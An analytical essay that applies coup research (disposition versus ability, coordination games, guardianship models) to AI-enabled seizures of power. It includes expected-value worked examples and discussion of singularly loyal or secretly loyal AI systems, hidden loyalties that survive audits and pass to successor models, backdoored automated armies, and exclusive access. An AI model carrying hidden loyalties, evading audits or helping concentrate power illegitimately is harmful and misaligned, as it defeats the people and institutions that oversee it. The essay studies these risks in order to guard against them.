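# Does Advanced AI Change the Ability to Stage a Coup, the Disposition to Try, or Both?

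## How political scientists separate wanting a coup from being able to stage one

A coup d'état is a sudden, illegal seizure of state power by people inside the state, most often army officers. Political scientists who study coups look for two conditions, usually called disposition and ability. Disposition means wanting power enough to risk prison or death for it, and ability means having a fair chance of taking it. A coup requires both, and an army can have plenty of one without the other.

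In 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published a report on AI-enabled coups, in which one person or a small group relies on advanced AI to seize state power. Such a coup would still need someone who wanted it and could carry it out, so the older distinction between wanting a coup and being able to stage one applies here too. But that distinction grew out of the study of armies, and parts of it fit a general better than a president or the head of an AI company.

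### What counts as a coup attempt

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, the 2011 article that introduced Powell and Thyne's dataset, gives a widely used definition of a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other state elites to unseat the sitting executive. "Illegal" rules out ordinary pressure, as in 2008, when a Thai general bluntly advised his prime minister to step down but broke no law. "Overt" rules out plots and rumors, which are hard to verify and which governments sometimes invent as an excuse for repression. "State elites" rules out rebels, crowds and foreign armies but includes civilian members of the government, such as Mamadou Dia, the prime minister of Senegal, whose attempt failed in 1962 because he could not win over the army. Counting only soldiers' coups would have left out cases like Dia's and tilted the record toward successes. An attempt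 counts even if nobody dies. It succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, so the men who removed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in August 1991 failed.

In a self-coup, also called an executive coup or *autogolpe*, a leader who holds office lawfully removes the checks on their own power by illegal means. Powell and Thyne exclude self-coups and removed 52 of them from their list of candidate events. President Yoon of South Korea's self-coup failed in December 2024, when he declared martial law and lifted it within hours. Chin and Wright, who compile a dataset of coups, wrote in Asia Times that month that about 80 percent of self-coups succeed. They added that the past decade had seen more self-coups than any other since the Second World War.

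Slow takeovers are harder to date. In an August 2025 AXRP podcast interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gives Venezuela as the clearest case. He describes it as a healthy democracy in the mid-twentieth century that had become an authoritarian state by 2020, after its leaders packed the courts and the legislature with loyalists. Many steps of that kind are legal or nearly so, and observers disagree about when the old order has ended.

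The people who might use AI to seize power are military officers, heads of state and the leaders of AI companies. An officer who used AI to topple a president would fit Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup, and a president who used it to shut down the courts would be staging a self-coup. A company leader holds no state post, so a seizure of power by one would fall outside both definitions unless officials or soldiers took part. The best statistics on past coups are therefore evidence mainly about officers and may not apply to heads of state or company leaders.

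### From opportunity to ability

The distinction between wanting a coup and being able to stage one goes back to the British political scientist Samuel Finer. In *The Man on Horseback* (1962), he asked why armies ever stay out of politics, since they are better organized than any civilian body, have a strong hold on public emotion and possess most of the weapons. Part of his answer was that soldiers are poor at running a complicated economy and lack the legitimacy to govern. He looked for the rest in an army's disposition to intervene and its opportunity to do so.

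In Finer's account, disposition combines motive and mood. The motives include a belief that the army must guard the national interest, loyalty to a class or region, concern for the army's own budget and privileges, and personal ambition. But officers can have these motives for years without acting on them, and Finer held that some emotion, often humiliation, has to prompt them to act. After Egypt's defeat in 1948, its officers blamed the king and the politicians for sending them to war with defective arms, and a small group of conspirators who had barely kept together during the war regrouped to overthrow the regime.

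Opportunity depends on conditions in the country outside the army. It is greatest when civilians depend on soldiers more than usual and when the army is popular while the government is not. In 1923 the German chancellor Gustav Stresemann faced separatists in the Rhineland, left-wing risings in three places and insubordinate troops in Bavaria. He had no support left but the army, and in practice he handed the functions of government to its commander. In Iraq in 1958, disposition and opportunity coincided. A group of officers had been conspiring for three years when the prime minister, Nuri es-Said, ordered troops to march through Baghdad on their way to Jordan. The troops he picked happened to be under the conspirators' command, and they took the key points of the capital and killed the king, the regent and Nuri.

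Later scholars kept Finer's concept of disposition but replaced opportunity with the narrower concept of ability. Peter Feaver (1999) divided the methods civilians use to control soldiers into those that affect the army's disposition to subvert control and those that affect its ability to do so. Powell (2012), in *Coups and Conflict*, adopted Feaver's version because Finer's relied heavily on public opinion, and many coups are over before the public knows about them. Powell defines ability as the capacity to organize and carry out a plot. Gläßel, González and Scharpf (2020), in *Grist to the mill of subversion*, define both terms more exactly: disposition is how much soldiers think a successful coup would improve their situation, and ability is the chance that an attempt removes the government and that no counter-coup then reverses it.

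Two hypothetical armies might both never stage a coup, one because its officers cannot and the other because they do not want to. In the first, the officers have not been paid for months and despise the president. The president has split them into rival commands, put informers in every barracks and given a separate guard its own tanks. Nearly every officer would welcome a coup, but none can safely ask another to join. The second army has a single chain of command and the only tanks in the capital. Its officers could easily seize the palace, but they live well and regard the government as legitimate. Counting coups would not distinguish the two armies, but they would react very differently to a shock. A secure way for officers to talk to one another might bring down the first government and make no difference to the second, while a public humiliation of the army might do the reverse.

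Ability and disposition are not fully independent. Finer wrote that one of the things that can turn an army's idle motives into a mood for action is its realization that nothing and nobody can stop it. In that case a gain in ability produces the disposition, which makes it harder to say which of them caused a particular coup.

### Three pictures of how a coup is won

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh examines what determines ability, meaning a coup's chance of success. The book draws on hundreds of hours of interviews about coup attempts in Ghana between 1967 and 1981, and on data on coups worldwide. Singh considers whether a coup is like a battle, won by the side with more military power, or like an election, won by the side with more support. He prefers to think of it as a coordination game, a situation where "each individual has an incentive to do what others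 are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *anyone planning a coup should read this first*).

Suppose ten commanders each control a battalion. One wants to seize power, and the other nine mildly prefer the government. But the nine most want to avoid a civil war inside the army and to avoid being on the losing side if there is one. The safe choice for each of them is therefore to do what they expect the other eight to do. The coup fails if they all expect one another to defend the government, and it succeeds if they all expect one another to stand aside. Game theorists call both outcomes equilibria, because in neither can a commander do better by changing course alone. The commanders have the same weapons and preferences in both cases, and only their expectations differ.

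A plotter who understands this tries to shape what officers expect of one another. Each officer must believe that the coup will win and that everyone else believes it too, Singh said in a 2019 interview excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn't Good for Coups*. Coup-makers have often tried to seize the radio station first because a broadcast reaches every barracks at the same moment, and every officer who hears it knows that the others have heard it too. The plotter claims victory instead of asking for help. "What you say is 'We've already won,'" Singh told the *New York Times*, in a passage that the Kellogg Institute reprinted. Davidson describes another trick from Singh's book, in which the plotters gather the top commanders in a room and announce that everyone present has already agreed. When nobody objects, each commander takes the others' silence for consent.

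In 2019, the Venezuelan opposition leader Juan Guaidó called on the army to rise in a dawn video on Twitter, with a few low-ranking soldiers behind him. In GZERO Media's *Why Juan Guaidó’s “Coup” Failed*, Singh pointed out that a commander was unlikely to let state intelligence see him following Guaidó's account, and that anyone who did watch could not tell who was backing Guaidó. Generals at his side would have given a completely different impression.

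Davidson thinks that a tenth of an army might be enough to carry out a coup if it storms the right buildings, frightens the main commanders into silence and gives the rest reason to think that the coup has already succeeded. The other nine-tenths may dislike the result, but they have no safe way to find out who else does. He thinks a rebel third would lose, however, if the other two-thirds supported the government and each of them knew that the others did.

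How far the coordination picture displaces the other two is open to dispute. Force still counts in it, since a bluff needs some tanks in the street to be believable. Rank counts too, and a review of the book in Australian Outlook notes a high correlation between the seniority of coup-makers and their success. Public support also seems to matter, though more slowly. Powell cites research that credits mass opposition with defeating the Soviet coup of 1991, and Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that took power and then gave it up because too much of society would not cooperate. The legal scholar Kenneth Anderson makes a broader complaint in *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups* (2016), arguing that a country where bloodless coups are routine needs a different analysis from one like Chile, where the 1973 coup was a complete break with legitimacy. That seems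 right, but the difference can be put in Singh's terms. Officers readily believe that their colleagues will go along with a coup when coups are routine, but if nobody can remember one, they may hear the same broadcast as wild talk from a few men who will soon be in jail.

### Why attempts and successes are different outcomes

Powell and Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded, or 49.7 percent. This rate covers only people who tried, and no dataset records the officers who considered their chances and decided against it. People mostly try when they expect to win, so the rate can't be taken as the odds for any officer who might attempt a coup. Failure can mean execution or exile for the plotters, and others may suffer too: Powell's examples include a purge of the officer corps in Kenya and massacres in Liberia of the ethnic groups associated with a coup.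 He therefore expects plotters to hold back until their chances look good enough to justify the risk.

A hypothetical example shows how this affects the evidence. Suppose there are forty groups of officers, and each will attempt a coup only if it has at least a 50 percent chance of success. Twenty groups have a 60 percent chance, and the other twenty have a 35 percent chance. Only the stronger twenty try, and about 12 succeed. If a new technology then raises the weaker groups' chances to 50 percent without changing the stronger groups' chances, all forty try, and about 22 succeed. The success rate falls from 60 to 55 percent, even though half the groups have become more capable and none have become less capable.

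Suppose instead that the technology doesn't change any group's chances, but the weaker groups become tempted or frightened enough to accept odds of 35 percent. Again all forty try, and this time about 19 succeed. Attempts double in both cases, first because ability rose and then because disposition did, so we couldn't tell from the number of attempts alone which had changed.

The same doubt applies to real figures. Coup attempts have become rarer since the mid-1960s, yet 12 of the 18 that Powell and Thyne recorded from 2003 onward succeeded. Plotters may now try only when they are confident, or the remaining targets may be weaker, and 18 cases are too few to tell. The 80 percent success rate of self-coups also doesn't prove that presidents are more able than generals, since presidents may just wait for better odds. One remedy is to estimate attempts and outcomes together. Zhu Qi's working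 paper *Coups and Regimes* does this with a statistical model designed for samples of this kind, based on the hypothesis that the expected outcome of a coup is a main cause of the attempt.

Ability and disposition are harder to separate in the case of advanced AI because there are no past cases to count. AI might make a coup more likely to succeed, for instance by doing work for which plotters now need other people. It might also make more people want to try, by increasing what they could gain or what they would lose if a rival moved first. Which effect is larger matters to forecasters partly because ability is easier to observe. Outsiders can in principle check who controls which systems and what those systems can do, whereas disposition depends on ambitions and fears that people have strong reasons to hide. The answer also affects how many of the additional attempts would succeed, and it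 may differ for a general, a president and the head of an AI company. If Finer was right about mood, greater ability may also increase disposition, because a group that finds nobody can stop it may begin to want power it had never seriously considered seizing.

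## A simple model of the decision to attempt a coup, with AI added

Someone considering a coup is choosing between a gamble and their current situation. Economists model such choices by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results, which gives the gamble's expected value. Applied to coups, this method shows how ability and disposition combine, and why it is hard to tell which of them caused an attempt when both have changed.

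### The decision rule

Let p be an actor's chance of success, V the value of ruling, L the loss from failure and S the value of not trying. An attempt brings V with probability p and costs L with probability 1 − p. The actor prefers to attempt a coup when

pV − (1 − p)L > S

The left side equals p(V + L) − L. Adding L to both sides and dividing by V + L gives

p > (S + L) / (V + L)

The fraction on the right is the threshold probability, the lowest chance of success that the actor will accept. In this model, p represents ability and the threshold represents disposition. A lower threshold means a stronger disposition.

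The values can reflect more than self-interest. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, list personal aggrandisement, ideology and the belief that not seizing power would lead to catastrophe as possible motives. Ambition and ideology raise V, while the fear of catastrophe lowers S. For someone who would hate to rule illegally, V may be lower than S. The threshold is then above 1, so they wouldn't attempt a coup even if AI guaranteed success. For an officer who expects to be shot in next week's purge, waiting is as bad as failing, so the threshold is zero and any chance of success is enough for them to try.

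Versions of this rule appear throughout the research on coups. *How Mechanization Shapes Coups* (Choulis, Mehrl and colleagues, 2022) describes a consensus, citing Thyne and Powell, that incentives and opportunities together shape the expected utility of a plot. The rule also fits the two ways of controlling soldiers that Powell adopted from Feaver, since one raises the threshold and the other lowers p.

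Real events are often hard to sort this way. Thyne (2010), in *Supporter of stability or agent of agitation?*, found that hostile signals from the United States made coups in Latin America more likely between 1960 and 1999, and supportive signals made them less likely. This correlation is compatible with a change in V, p, or both. A hostile signal might raise V by leading plotters to expect American recognition once they rule. It might also raise p by persuading other officers that the government is finished.

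*Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) uses the same rule with S set to zero. Its threshold is 1/(1 + b/k), where b is the benefit of success and k is the loss from failure. In the notation used here, that threshold is L/(V + L). Setting S to zero is harmless for many purposes, but it leaves out people's fear of what will happen to them if they wait.

### A worked example

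Suppose a senior official has V = 100, L = 100 and S = 20. All the numbers in this example are illustrative, and only the relative sizes of V, L and S matter. The threshold is (20 + 100) / (100 + 100), or 0.60. If the official's chance of success is 0.10, an attempt is worth 0.10 × 100 − 0.90 × 100 = −80. Doing nothing is worth 20, so the official does nothing.

Suppose advanced AI then doubles V to 200. Davidson and his co-authors give two reasons it might. A new ruler could replace even close allies with AI systems instead of having to share power with them, and could use AI to stay in power indefinitely. Suppose also that AI creates a 30 percent chance that a rival seizes power first, an outcome the official values at −80. Not trying is now worth 0.70 × 20 + 0.30 × (−80), or −10. The threshold falls to (−10 + 100) / (200 + 100), which is 0.30.

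Finally, let AI raise the chance of success from 0.10 to 0.35 by doing work for which the official would otherwise need other people.

| What AI changes | Chance of success | Threshold | Value of attempting | Value of not trying | Attempt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10 | 0.60 | −80 | 20 | No |
| Ability only | 0.35 | 0.60 | −30 | 20 | No |
| Disposition only | 0.10 | 0.30 | −70 | −10 | No |
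| Both | 0.35 | 0.30 | 5 | −10 | Yes |

Neither change alone is enough for the official to attempt a coup. Better odds raise the chance of success to 35 percent, but an official with the old disposition still wants 60 percent. A frightened and tempted official with the old odds still has only a 10 percent chance. The change in disposition also needs both of its parts, because the larger prize alone would lower the threshold to 40 percent and the fear of a rival alone would lower it to 45 percent, both still above 35 percent.

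The attempt in the last row fails about two times in three and has an expected value of only 5. The official makes the attempt mainly because waiting has become worse.

### Why the order of counting matters

We can measure how much ability and disposition each contribute to the official's decision using the net gain from attempting a coup, which is the value of attempting minus the value of not trying. AI raises the net gain by 115, from −100 to 15.

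If we count the change in ability first, it raises the net gain from −100 to −50, a contribution of 50, and the change in disposition contributes the remaining 65. If we count disposition first, it raises the net gain from −100 to −60, a contribution of 40, and ability contributes the remaining 75. The change we count second looks more important in both calculations, even though the facts are the same.

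The 25 points that shift between ability and disposition exist only because AI raises both the chance of success and the prize. It adds 0.25 to the chance of success and 100 to the prize, and 0.25 × 100 is 25. We could split the 25 points evenly, which would credit ability with 62.5 in total and disposition with 52.5, but an even split is only a convention.

The problem is worse when we look at the attempt itself, because it either happens or doesn't. If an official acquires powerful AI in the spring, hears about a rival's plans in the autumn, and then attempts a coup, fear will seem to be the cause. If the order were reversed, the AI would seem to be the cause. Historians could establish which came last, but that would not show that it mattered more.

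The order of counting doesn't matter when one change is sufficient and the other isn't. If AI had raised the official's chance of success to 0.65, the change in ability alone would have produced the attempt, while the change in disposition alone still would not have. So it makes sense to say that ability dominates if AI makes success very likely, and that disposition dominates if people already have reasonable odds but choose not to act on them. In the cases in between, which one dominates depends on which change is counted first.

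### What matters at the margin

A better question is which change would now do more to move a particular actor toward an attempt. The net gain from an attempt is p(V + L) − L − S, so raising p by one percentage point adds (V + L)/100. Raising V by one unit adds only p, because the actor enjoys the prize only if they win. Lowering S by one unit adds a full unit, whatever the odds of success.

For the official before AI, an extra percentage point of p is worth 2 units. To have the same effect, the prize would have to grow by 20 units, a fifth of its value, or the risk of a rival's coup would have to rise by two percentage points, since each point lowers S by 1. With all of AI's changes included, an extra point of p is worth 3 units, and the prize would have to grow by less than 9 units out of 200 to match it. The temptation of a larger prize therefore has little effect on people who are unlikely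 to win, but fear of a rival's coup can move them even when their odds are poor.

The answer depends on both these exchange rates and how quickly ability and disposition change, which may be at very different speeds. An official's odds of success might improve by a few percentage points a year as agencies adopt AI, while a single intelligence report could raise the perceived risk of a rival's coup by thirty points in an afternoon.

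Whether a change in ability or disposition is more likely to lead to a coup attempt also depends on the starting point, so the answer could differ between two people in the same country at the same time. Suppose a general has a 55 percent chance of success and a threshold of 60 percent, while the head of an AI company has a 5 percent chance and a threshold of 40 percent. A modest scare could lower the general's threshold enough to prompt an attempt. The company head would have to become almost indifferent to failure to accept a 5 percent chance, so a large gain in ability is the more plausible route.

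### From one actor to many

A country has many people who might seize power, each with their own odds of success and threshold for acting. Only those with both good enough odds and a low enough threshold are ready to act, so their number can't exceed the number who meet the rarer of the two conditions.

Suppose fifty senior figures all start with the official's original numbers. In one country, AI lowers everyone's threshold to 30 percent, but only two people control the most capable systems and have a 35 percent chance of success. Those two are ready to attempt a coup. Giving ten more people the same access would raise the number to twelve, whereas a little more fear would add nobody. In another country, everyone has a 35 percent chance, but only three people are tempted by the larger prize and fear a rival. Those three are ready, and more fear and temptation would add to their number. The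 second country is less realistic, since wide access to AI would also help those defending the government. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing AI capabilities among several independent groups so that no small group has them to itself.

Their report contains no claim about how many people would seek power in this way, so it is mostly an argument about p. To turn it into a forecast, we would need to know how thresholds are distributed among the few people likely to have the best odds.

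Data on past coups are less helpful here than they seem. Baker and co-authors fit their model to records from about 130 countries between 1950 and 2021, then simulate changes in it. Making the world more democratic by one standard deviation, which makes coups less rewarding in the model, reduces coup attempts by about 7 percent. Weakening regimes increases successful coups by about 15 percent but does not increase attempts. However, the model assumes that an attempt occurs whenever its benefits are positive, regardless of how strong the regime is, so weakening regimes could not have changed the number of attempts. The simulation therefore isn't evidence that disposition determines whether people try and ability only whether they win.

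The success rate may be more informative. Capozza (2026) argues in *When Coups Win* that plotters move as soon as their prospects justify the risk, so the success rate reflects their own ratio of risk to reward rather than the strength of the regimes they attack. Under the rule, people whose odds improve gradually will act as soon as p reaches their threshold and succeed about as often as that threshold implies. If AI slowly raised ability without changing disposition, we should expect more attempts with a roughly stable success rate. If it lowered thresholds, the additional attempts should fail more often. This test would be unreliable if AI capabilities jumped suddenly, because plotters' odds could rise far above their thresholds before they acted.

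### How ability and disposition leak into each other

So far p and the threshold have moved separately, but one cause can easily move both. A plotter who needs fewer allies has a better chance of success, because fewer people can refuse or inform on the plot. The plotter also has fewer people to reward afterwards, which raises V. Treating the change as one of ability alone would therefore be arbitrary.

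Older military resources have similar effects. Sudduth (2016), in *Coup-proofing and civil war*, reviews research on rulers who give their armies more money and equipment to keep them content. This makes officers less willing to rebel but more able to, so the threshold and p both rise. According to Choulis and co-authors, armored vehicles could help plotters seize key buildings (p), keep officers happy with their equipment (S) and make a clash between army units more damaging (L).

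Disposition can also affect ability. In the model used by Baker and colleagues, a coup succeeds if enough people join, and each person joins only if the odds justify the risk. If people know the regime's strength almost exactly and the benefit of winning equals the cost of failing, a coup can topple any regime that would fall if half of the potential participants joined. Doubling the benefit raises that share to two-thirds. A regime that would fall only if 60 percent joined therefore survives in the first case and falls in the second, even though the plotters have no new weapons. This effect would weaken if AI did the participants' work, because machines don't need to be offered a share of the gains.

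Opportunity may also create a motive. Davidson and colleagues suggest that leaders "might only contemplate seizing power if they are presented with a clear opportunity." On one reading, the rule needs no change. The leader always had a threshold of, say, 0.30, but had no reason to think about a coup while the chance of success was 0.10, so only ability has changed. On a stronger reading, close to Finer's remarks about mood, the opportunity makes the leader want power more, so V rises because p did.

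An observer would have trouble telling these two cases apart, since in both a loyal leader suddenly turns disloyal. Removing the opportunity would prevent the attempt in either case. But if the opportunity creates the wish, limits on ability also keep some people from wanting to seize power. Davidson and colleagues give this as one reason to expect safeguards to help even though a powerful leader might remove some of them.

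The disposition to seize power can also lead someone to create the ability. A head of state who already wants to rule alone could create an opening by pressing for military AI that puts presidential orders above the law, and a company leader could do so by ordering the training of secretly loyal systems. Davidson and co-authors think the most plausible scenarios start with someone seeking a more moderate amount of power. In that case, ability and disposition might grow together in small steps, as each success makes the next easier and more attractive.

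### What guardianship models add

Governments choose how much power to give the people who might overthrow them, a choice the simple rule leaves out. Economists and political scientists study this choice through the guardianship dilemma, the problem that a force strong enough to protect a government is also strong enough to overthrow it. *Quis Custodiet Ipsos Custodes?* (Besley and Robinson, 2010) models governments that decide how strong an army to build, knowing that it might later stage a coup. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) summarizes the model as showing that a ruler who cannot credibly promise soldiers high enough pay keeps the army small and accepts being weaker. McMahon and Slantchev object that the model explains coups poorly because none ever happen in it.

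Their own model adds an enemy. A ruler gives a general resources, and the general either stays loyal or attempts a coup. Whoever is in charge must then defeat an outside threat to enjoy the benefits of power. Let b be what the general gets from the existing order, on a scale where ruling is worth 1 and defeat is worth 0, and let c be the cost of staging a coup. F is the fighting strength of the general's forces and T the size of the threat. The ruler's own guards have a strength of 1, so a coup succeeds with probability p = F/(F + 1). The general survives the threat with probability F/(F + T). Rearranging the condition for disloyalty gives

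p > b + c(1 + T/F)

The army's strength, F, appears on both sides here. A stronger army is more likely to win a coup and to survive the enemy afterwards, which makes the coup more worthwhile. Take b = 0.25 and c = 0.30, the values that McMahon and Slantchev use for their graphs, and let the army and the threat both have a strength of 4. The general's chance of success is 0.80 and the threshold is 0.85, so the general stays loyal. If the ruler doubles the army's strength to 8, the chance rises to 0.89 and the threshold falls to 0.70. The extra strength adds to the general's ability, but in this case it lowers the threshold by more than it raises the chance of success.

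The formula also implies that a larger threat makes the general more loyal, because the enemy remains after a coup. After Malian soldiers overthrew President Amadou Toumani Touré in 2012, the state still had to fight the Tuareg rebellion. Danger had the opposite effect on the official in the worked example, because a successful coup would have forestalled the rival. So by making the world more threatening, AI might restrain a plotter if the threat is a foreign enemy that any ruler would have to face, or encourage a plotter to hurry if the threat is a domestic rival. AI powerful enough to secure the country against foreign enemies would weaken that restraint, because T would become small relative to F.

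When the ruler knows the size of the threat, McMahon and Slantchev find that coups never occur, because the ruler keeps the army just small enough to ensure the general's loyalty, even if this leaves the country poorly defended. Coups become possible when the general knows more about the threat than the ruler does. A ruler who is convinced the danger is great builds up the army, and if the danger is actually small, the general uses it against the ruler.

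The model assumes that the ruler can see how competent and well equipped the general is. That is reasonable for tanks, but a government might not know what an AI company's unreleased systems can do. The government could then give the company too much power even if it judged every foreign threat correctly. McMahon and Slantchev stress that they are not offering a general model of coups. The model also leaves out how plotters recruit one another, where AI might make the greatest difference.

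### Acting on mistaken beliefs

People decide whether to attempt a coup based on their estimate of p, the chance of success, and that estimate can be wrong. Suppose the official in the worked example believes that p is 0.35 when it is really 0.20. The official makes the attempt because 0.35 is above the threshold of 0.30. But the attempt has an 80% chance of failing and is worth −40, compared with −10 for waiting. Someone who believes that p is 0.20 when it is really 0.50 makes the opposite mistake and stays loyal.

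AI could widen the gap between the chance of success plotters expect and the actual chance, p, since nobody has experience of using AI to seize a state and plotters may trust impressive demonstrations too much. Overconfident people would then be overrepresented among those who try. But where a coup is a coordination game of the kind Singh describes, a mistaken belief that it will succeed can raise p enough to make the belief correct.

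Beliefs about S may be just as important. Milan Svolik, a political scientist, argues that officers sometimes stage coups because they wrongly believe that a ruler has broken promises to the army. Sudduth attributes such errors in autocracies to how little officers know about their leaders' policies and plans. In the worked example, with V at 200 and p at 0.35, the official attempts a coup if they estimate the risk of a rival's coup at more than 15 percent and waits if the estimate is lower. If the true risk were 5 percent, an official who put it at 30 percent would attempt a coup to forestall one that probably wasn't coming.

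## The case that AI raises ability by replacing collaborators

In the worked example, the official's odds improved because AI did work that would otherwise have required collaborators. Davidson and colleagues make the most detailed case that this could happen. They consider AI that surpasses top human experts at weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots that could replace soldiers. No system came close to this when their report came out in April 2025.

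"AI-Enabled Coups" starts from the fact that even dictators need help. Soldiers, officials and engineers can all refuse an order, stall or inform on a plot, and such refusals have stopped real seizures of power. The paper argues that advanced AI would make coups easier through systems loyal to a single leader, systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to powerful capabilities. It leaves open how many people would want to seize power, so these are claims about ability.

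### Singular loyalty

A singularly loyal AI system obeys one person or a small group instead of the law or an institution. It could replace the soldiers and officials who carry out a leader's orders, removing the risk that they refuse. But it would have to be able to do the whole job, since a drone that needs a human operator still depends on someone who can refuse. It would also have to put the leader's orders above the law, and the army or government would already have to rely on such systems for much of its work.

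A country could meet these conditions without anyone planning a coup. Armies will want autonomous weapons if their rivals have them, and the head of state, who is often the formal commander of the armed forces, can argue that machines should obey. In the AXRP interview, Davidson points out that nobody has ever expected a drone to check whether an order is legal. He isn't confident that the text of the US Constitution rules out a robot army loyal to the president, though he thinks its intent clearly does. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) says AI systems also appeal to governments because systems that remain under control don't build power bases of their own, take bribes or challenge authority out of conviction.

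Davidson and his co-authors expect close scrutiny of military AI and pressure to make it follow the law. However, rules are hard to write for a constitutional crisis in which the authorities disagree about what the law is. In one of their scenarios, an army trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state but never settles which comes first, so in some circumstances the robots would obey illegal orders from the head of state.

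Developers can also train AI systems to refuse. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the values that the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. They say that Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters (quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*). Researchers have begun to measure how much help models give to users who seek to shift power (*PowerBench*, 2026). But a trained refusal protects the public only as long as the person in charge can't retrain the system or replace it with a more obedient one.

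Even if an automated army were loyal only to the ruler, the ruler would still depend on the people who maintain and update it. There would be far fewer of them than the people a ruler needed before, but each could do much more damage. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists several ways someone else could take over such an army, including backdoors, cyberattacks and instructions inserted by insiders. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues more broadly that states are losing the capacity to govern the autonomous systems they adopt.

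### Secret loyalties

A secretly loyal system would appear to serve the institution that uses it while working for someone else. Such a system would be most useful to the head of an AI company, who has no legal claim to the army's obedience and so, unlike a head of state, cannot demand loyalty openly.

Secret loyalties in AI systems would remove the need for willing soldiers, because the army would buy and deploy the compromised systems. They could also remove the need for willing engineers. According to Davidson and colleagues, giving a prominent AI system a secret loyalty without anyone noticing would have been very difficult in 2025, partly because it would have taken a lot of technical work. If AI did that work, a company head might not need to tell any employee. Each compromised generation of systems could then pass its loyalty on to the next.

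This route would require AI that carries out its own research and development with little human oversight, and a hidden loyalty that survives testing by the company, outside auditors and the army. The loyalty would also have to guide the system flexibly in new situations, which is much harder to achieve than planting a few fixed misbehaviors. In the AXRP interview, Davidson adds that an army would use hundreds of specialized systems, and he doesn't know whether anyone could secretly control them all. The plotter would also risk discovery years later, if someone invented a better test and ran it on an old copy of the system.

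Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, suggested another deterrent. He said that a company that knows how to give an AI system hidden aims should worry that the system already has hidden aims of its own. Davidson replied that a company might have good evidence that its system is trustworthy, or might deploy it despite some doubt. But he accepted that a plotter would need to spread the system unusually widely, and that fear of losing control of it might make them hesitate.

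Governments could also protect themselves by buying from several suppliers. Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has used its own weapons to stage a coup. One reason he gives is that armies buy from many companies, which would all have to collude. AI systems from different developers could likewise monitor one another. But ten defense contractors would offer little protection if they all designed their products with the same company's AI, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88 percent of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces.

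Having several AI suppliers protects less against a head of state than against a company's chief executive, and may even make matters worse. If one company's systems are secretly loyal to its chief executive, another company's systems might expose them. But a president who wants openly obedient systems can buy them from any company willing to provide them. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call the recent dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War a "warning shot" for the risks of concentrated power. A supplier can refuse a government's demands, but its refusal matters much less if a competitor accepts the work.

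### Exclusive access

Exclusive access means that a few people can use much stronger AI than everyone else. The AI would replace experts whom plotters might otherwise consult, such as strategists, lawyers, propagandists, hackers and weapons designers. It would have to outperform human experts in these fields, and the plotters would need a large lead that lasted long enough to use. Unlike the other two risk factors, exclusive access doesn't require any army or ministry to have deployed AI.

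Such a lead could begin inside an AI company. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect the most advanced systems to run first within the companies that develop them, and some may never be released. They warn that power could then build up without anyone outside noticing. Access within a company might narrow further if AI replaced the researchers who now need to use the best models.

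The size of the lead depends on how fast AI improves once it automates its own development. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculate that progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. At that speed, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace. The calculation assumes that research keeps producing gains at its historical rate and that nothing, such as a shortage of computing power, slows progress. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on computing power as mixed.

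Davidson thinks it is unclear whether exclusive access alone could produce a coup, even with a large lead. He thinks the most obvious use for it would be to get advice on how to place loyal AI systems in the government and army. A plotter who didn't place such systems would have to build a separate armed force in secret, which depends on much more speculative claims about what AI could do.

One objection is that defenders will have AI too. Chan and colleagues say that the spread of AI capabilities could help preserve checks on power, and that AI might improve stability if it favors defense. Davidson answers that under exclusive access the defenders have weaker AI. Under singular loyalty, they may have equally good AI but no authority over the machines that matter. For example, a parliament's AI could analyze a president's plans and recommend a response, but it couldn't give orders to the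 army's robots.

The answer about authority is the stronger of the two because it doesn't depend on anyone keeping a technological lead. It also suggests that the defenders' AI would be most useful before the army deploys its robots. Good analysis could then show legislators that the command rules give one person too much power, while there is still time to change them.

### Fewer people to keep quiet

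A plotter who needs fewer people is more likely to keep the plot secret. Suppose that each recruit has a 5 percent chance of betraying the plot, independently of the others. The chance that nobody betrays it is 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7 percent, with 50 recruits, and 0.95⁵, or 77 percent, with 5 recruits.

| Chance that each recruit betrays the plot | Secrecy with 5 recruits | Secrecy with 10 recruits | Secrecy with 50 recruits |
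|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 61% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 0.5% |

Assume that each recruit independently has a 5 percent chance of leaking the plot, and that a plot succeeds half the time if it stays secret and never if it leaks. Cutting the number of recruits from 50 to 5 then raises the chance of success from about 4 percent to 39 percent. The benefit could be larger in practice, because plotters approach the people they trust most first, so those who need only five people can avoid the riskiest recruits.

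AI could also make plots easier to detect, for example by helping a government monitor its officers. But it would have to raise the chance that each recruit exposes the plot from 5 percent to 40 percent to cancel the benefit of the smaller group. A thorough surveillance state might achieve that. However, surveillance agencies usually answer to the head of state, so they would be better at protecting a president from generals than a parliament from the president.

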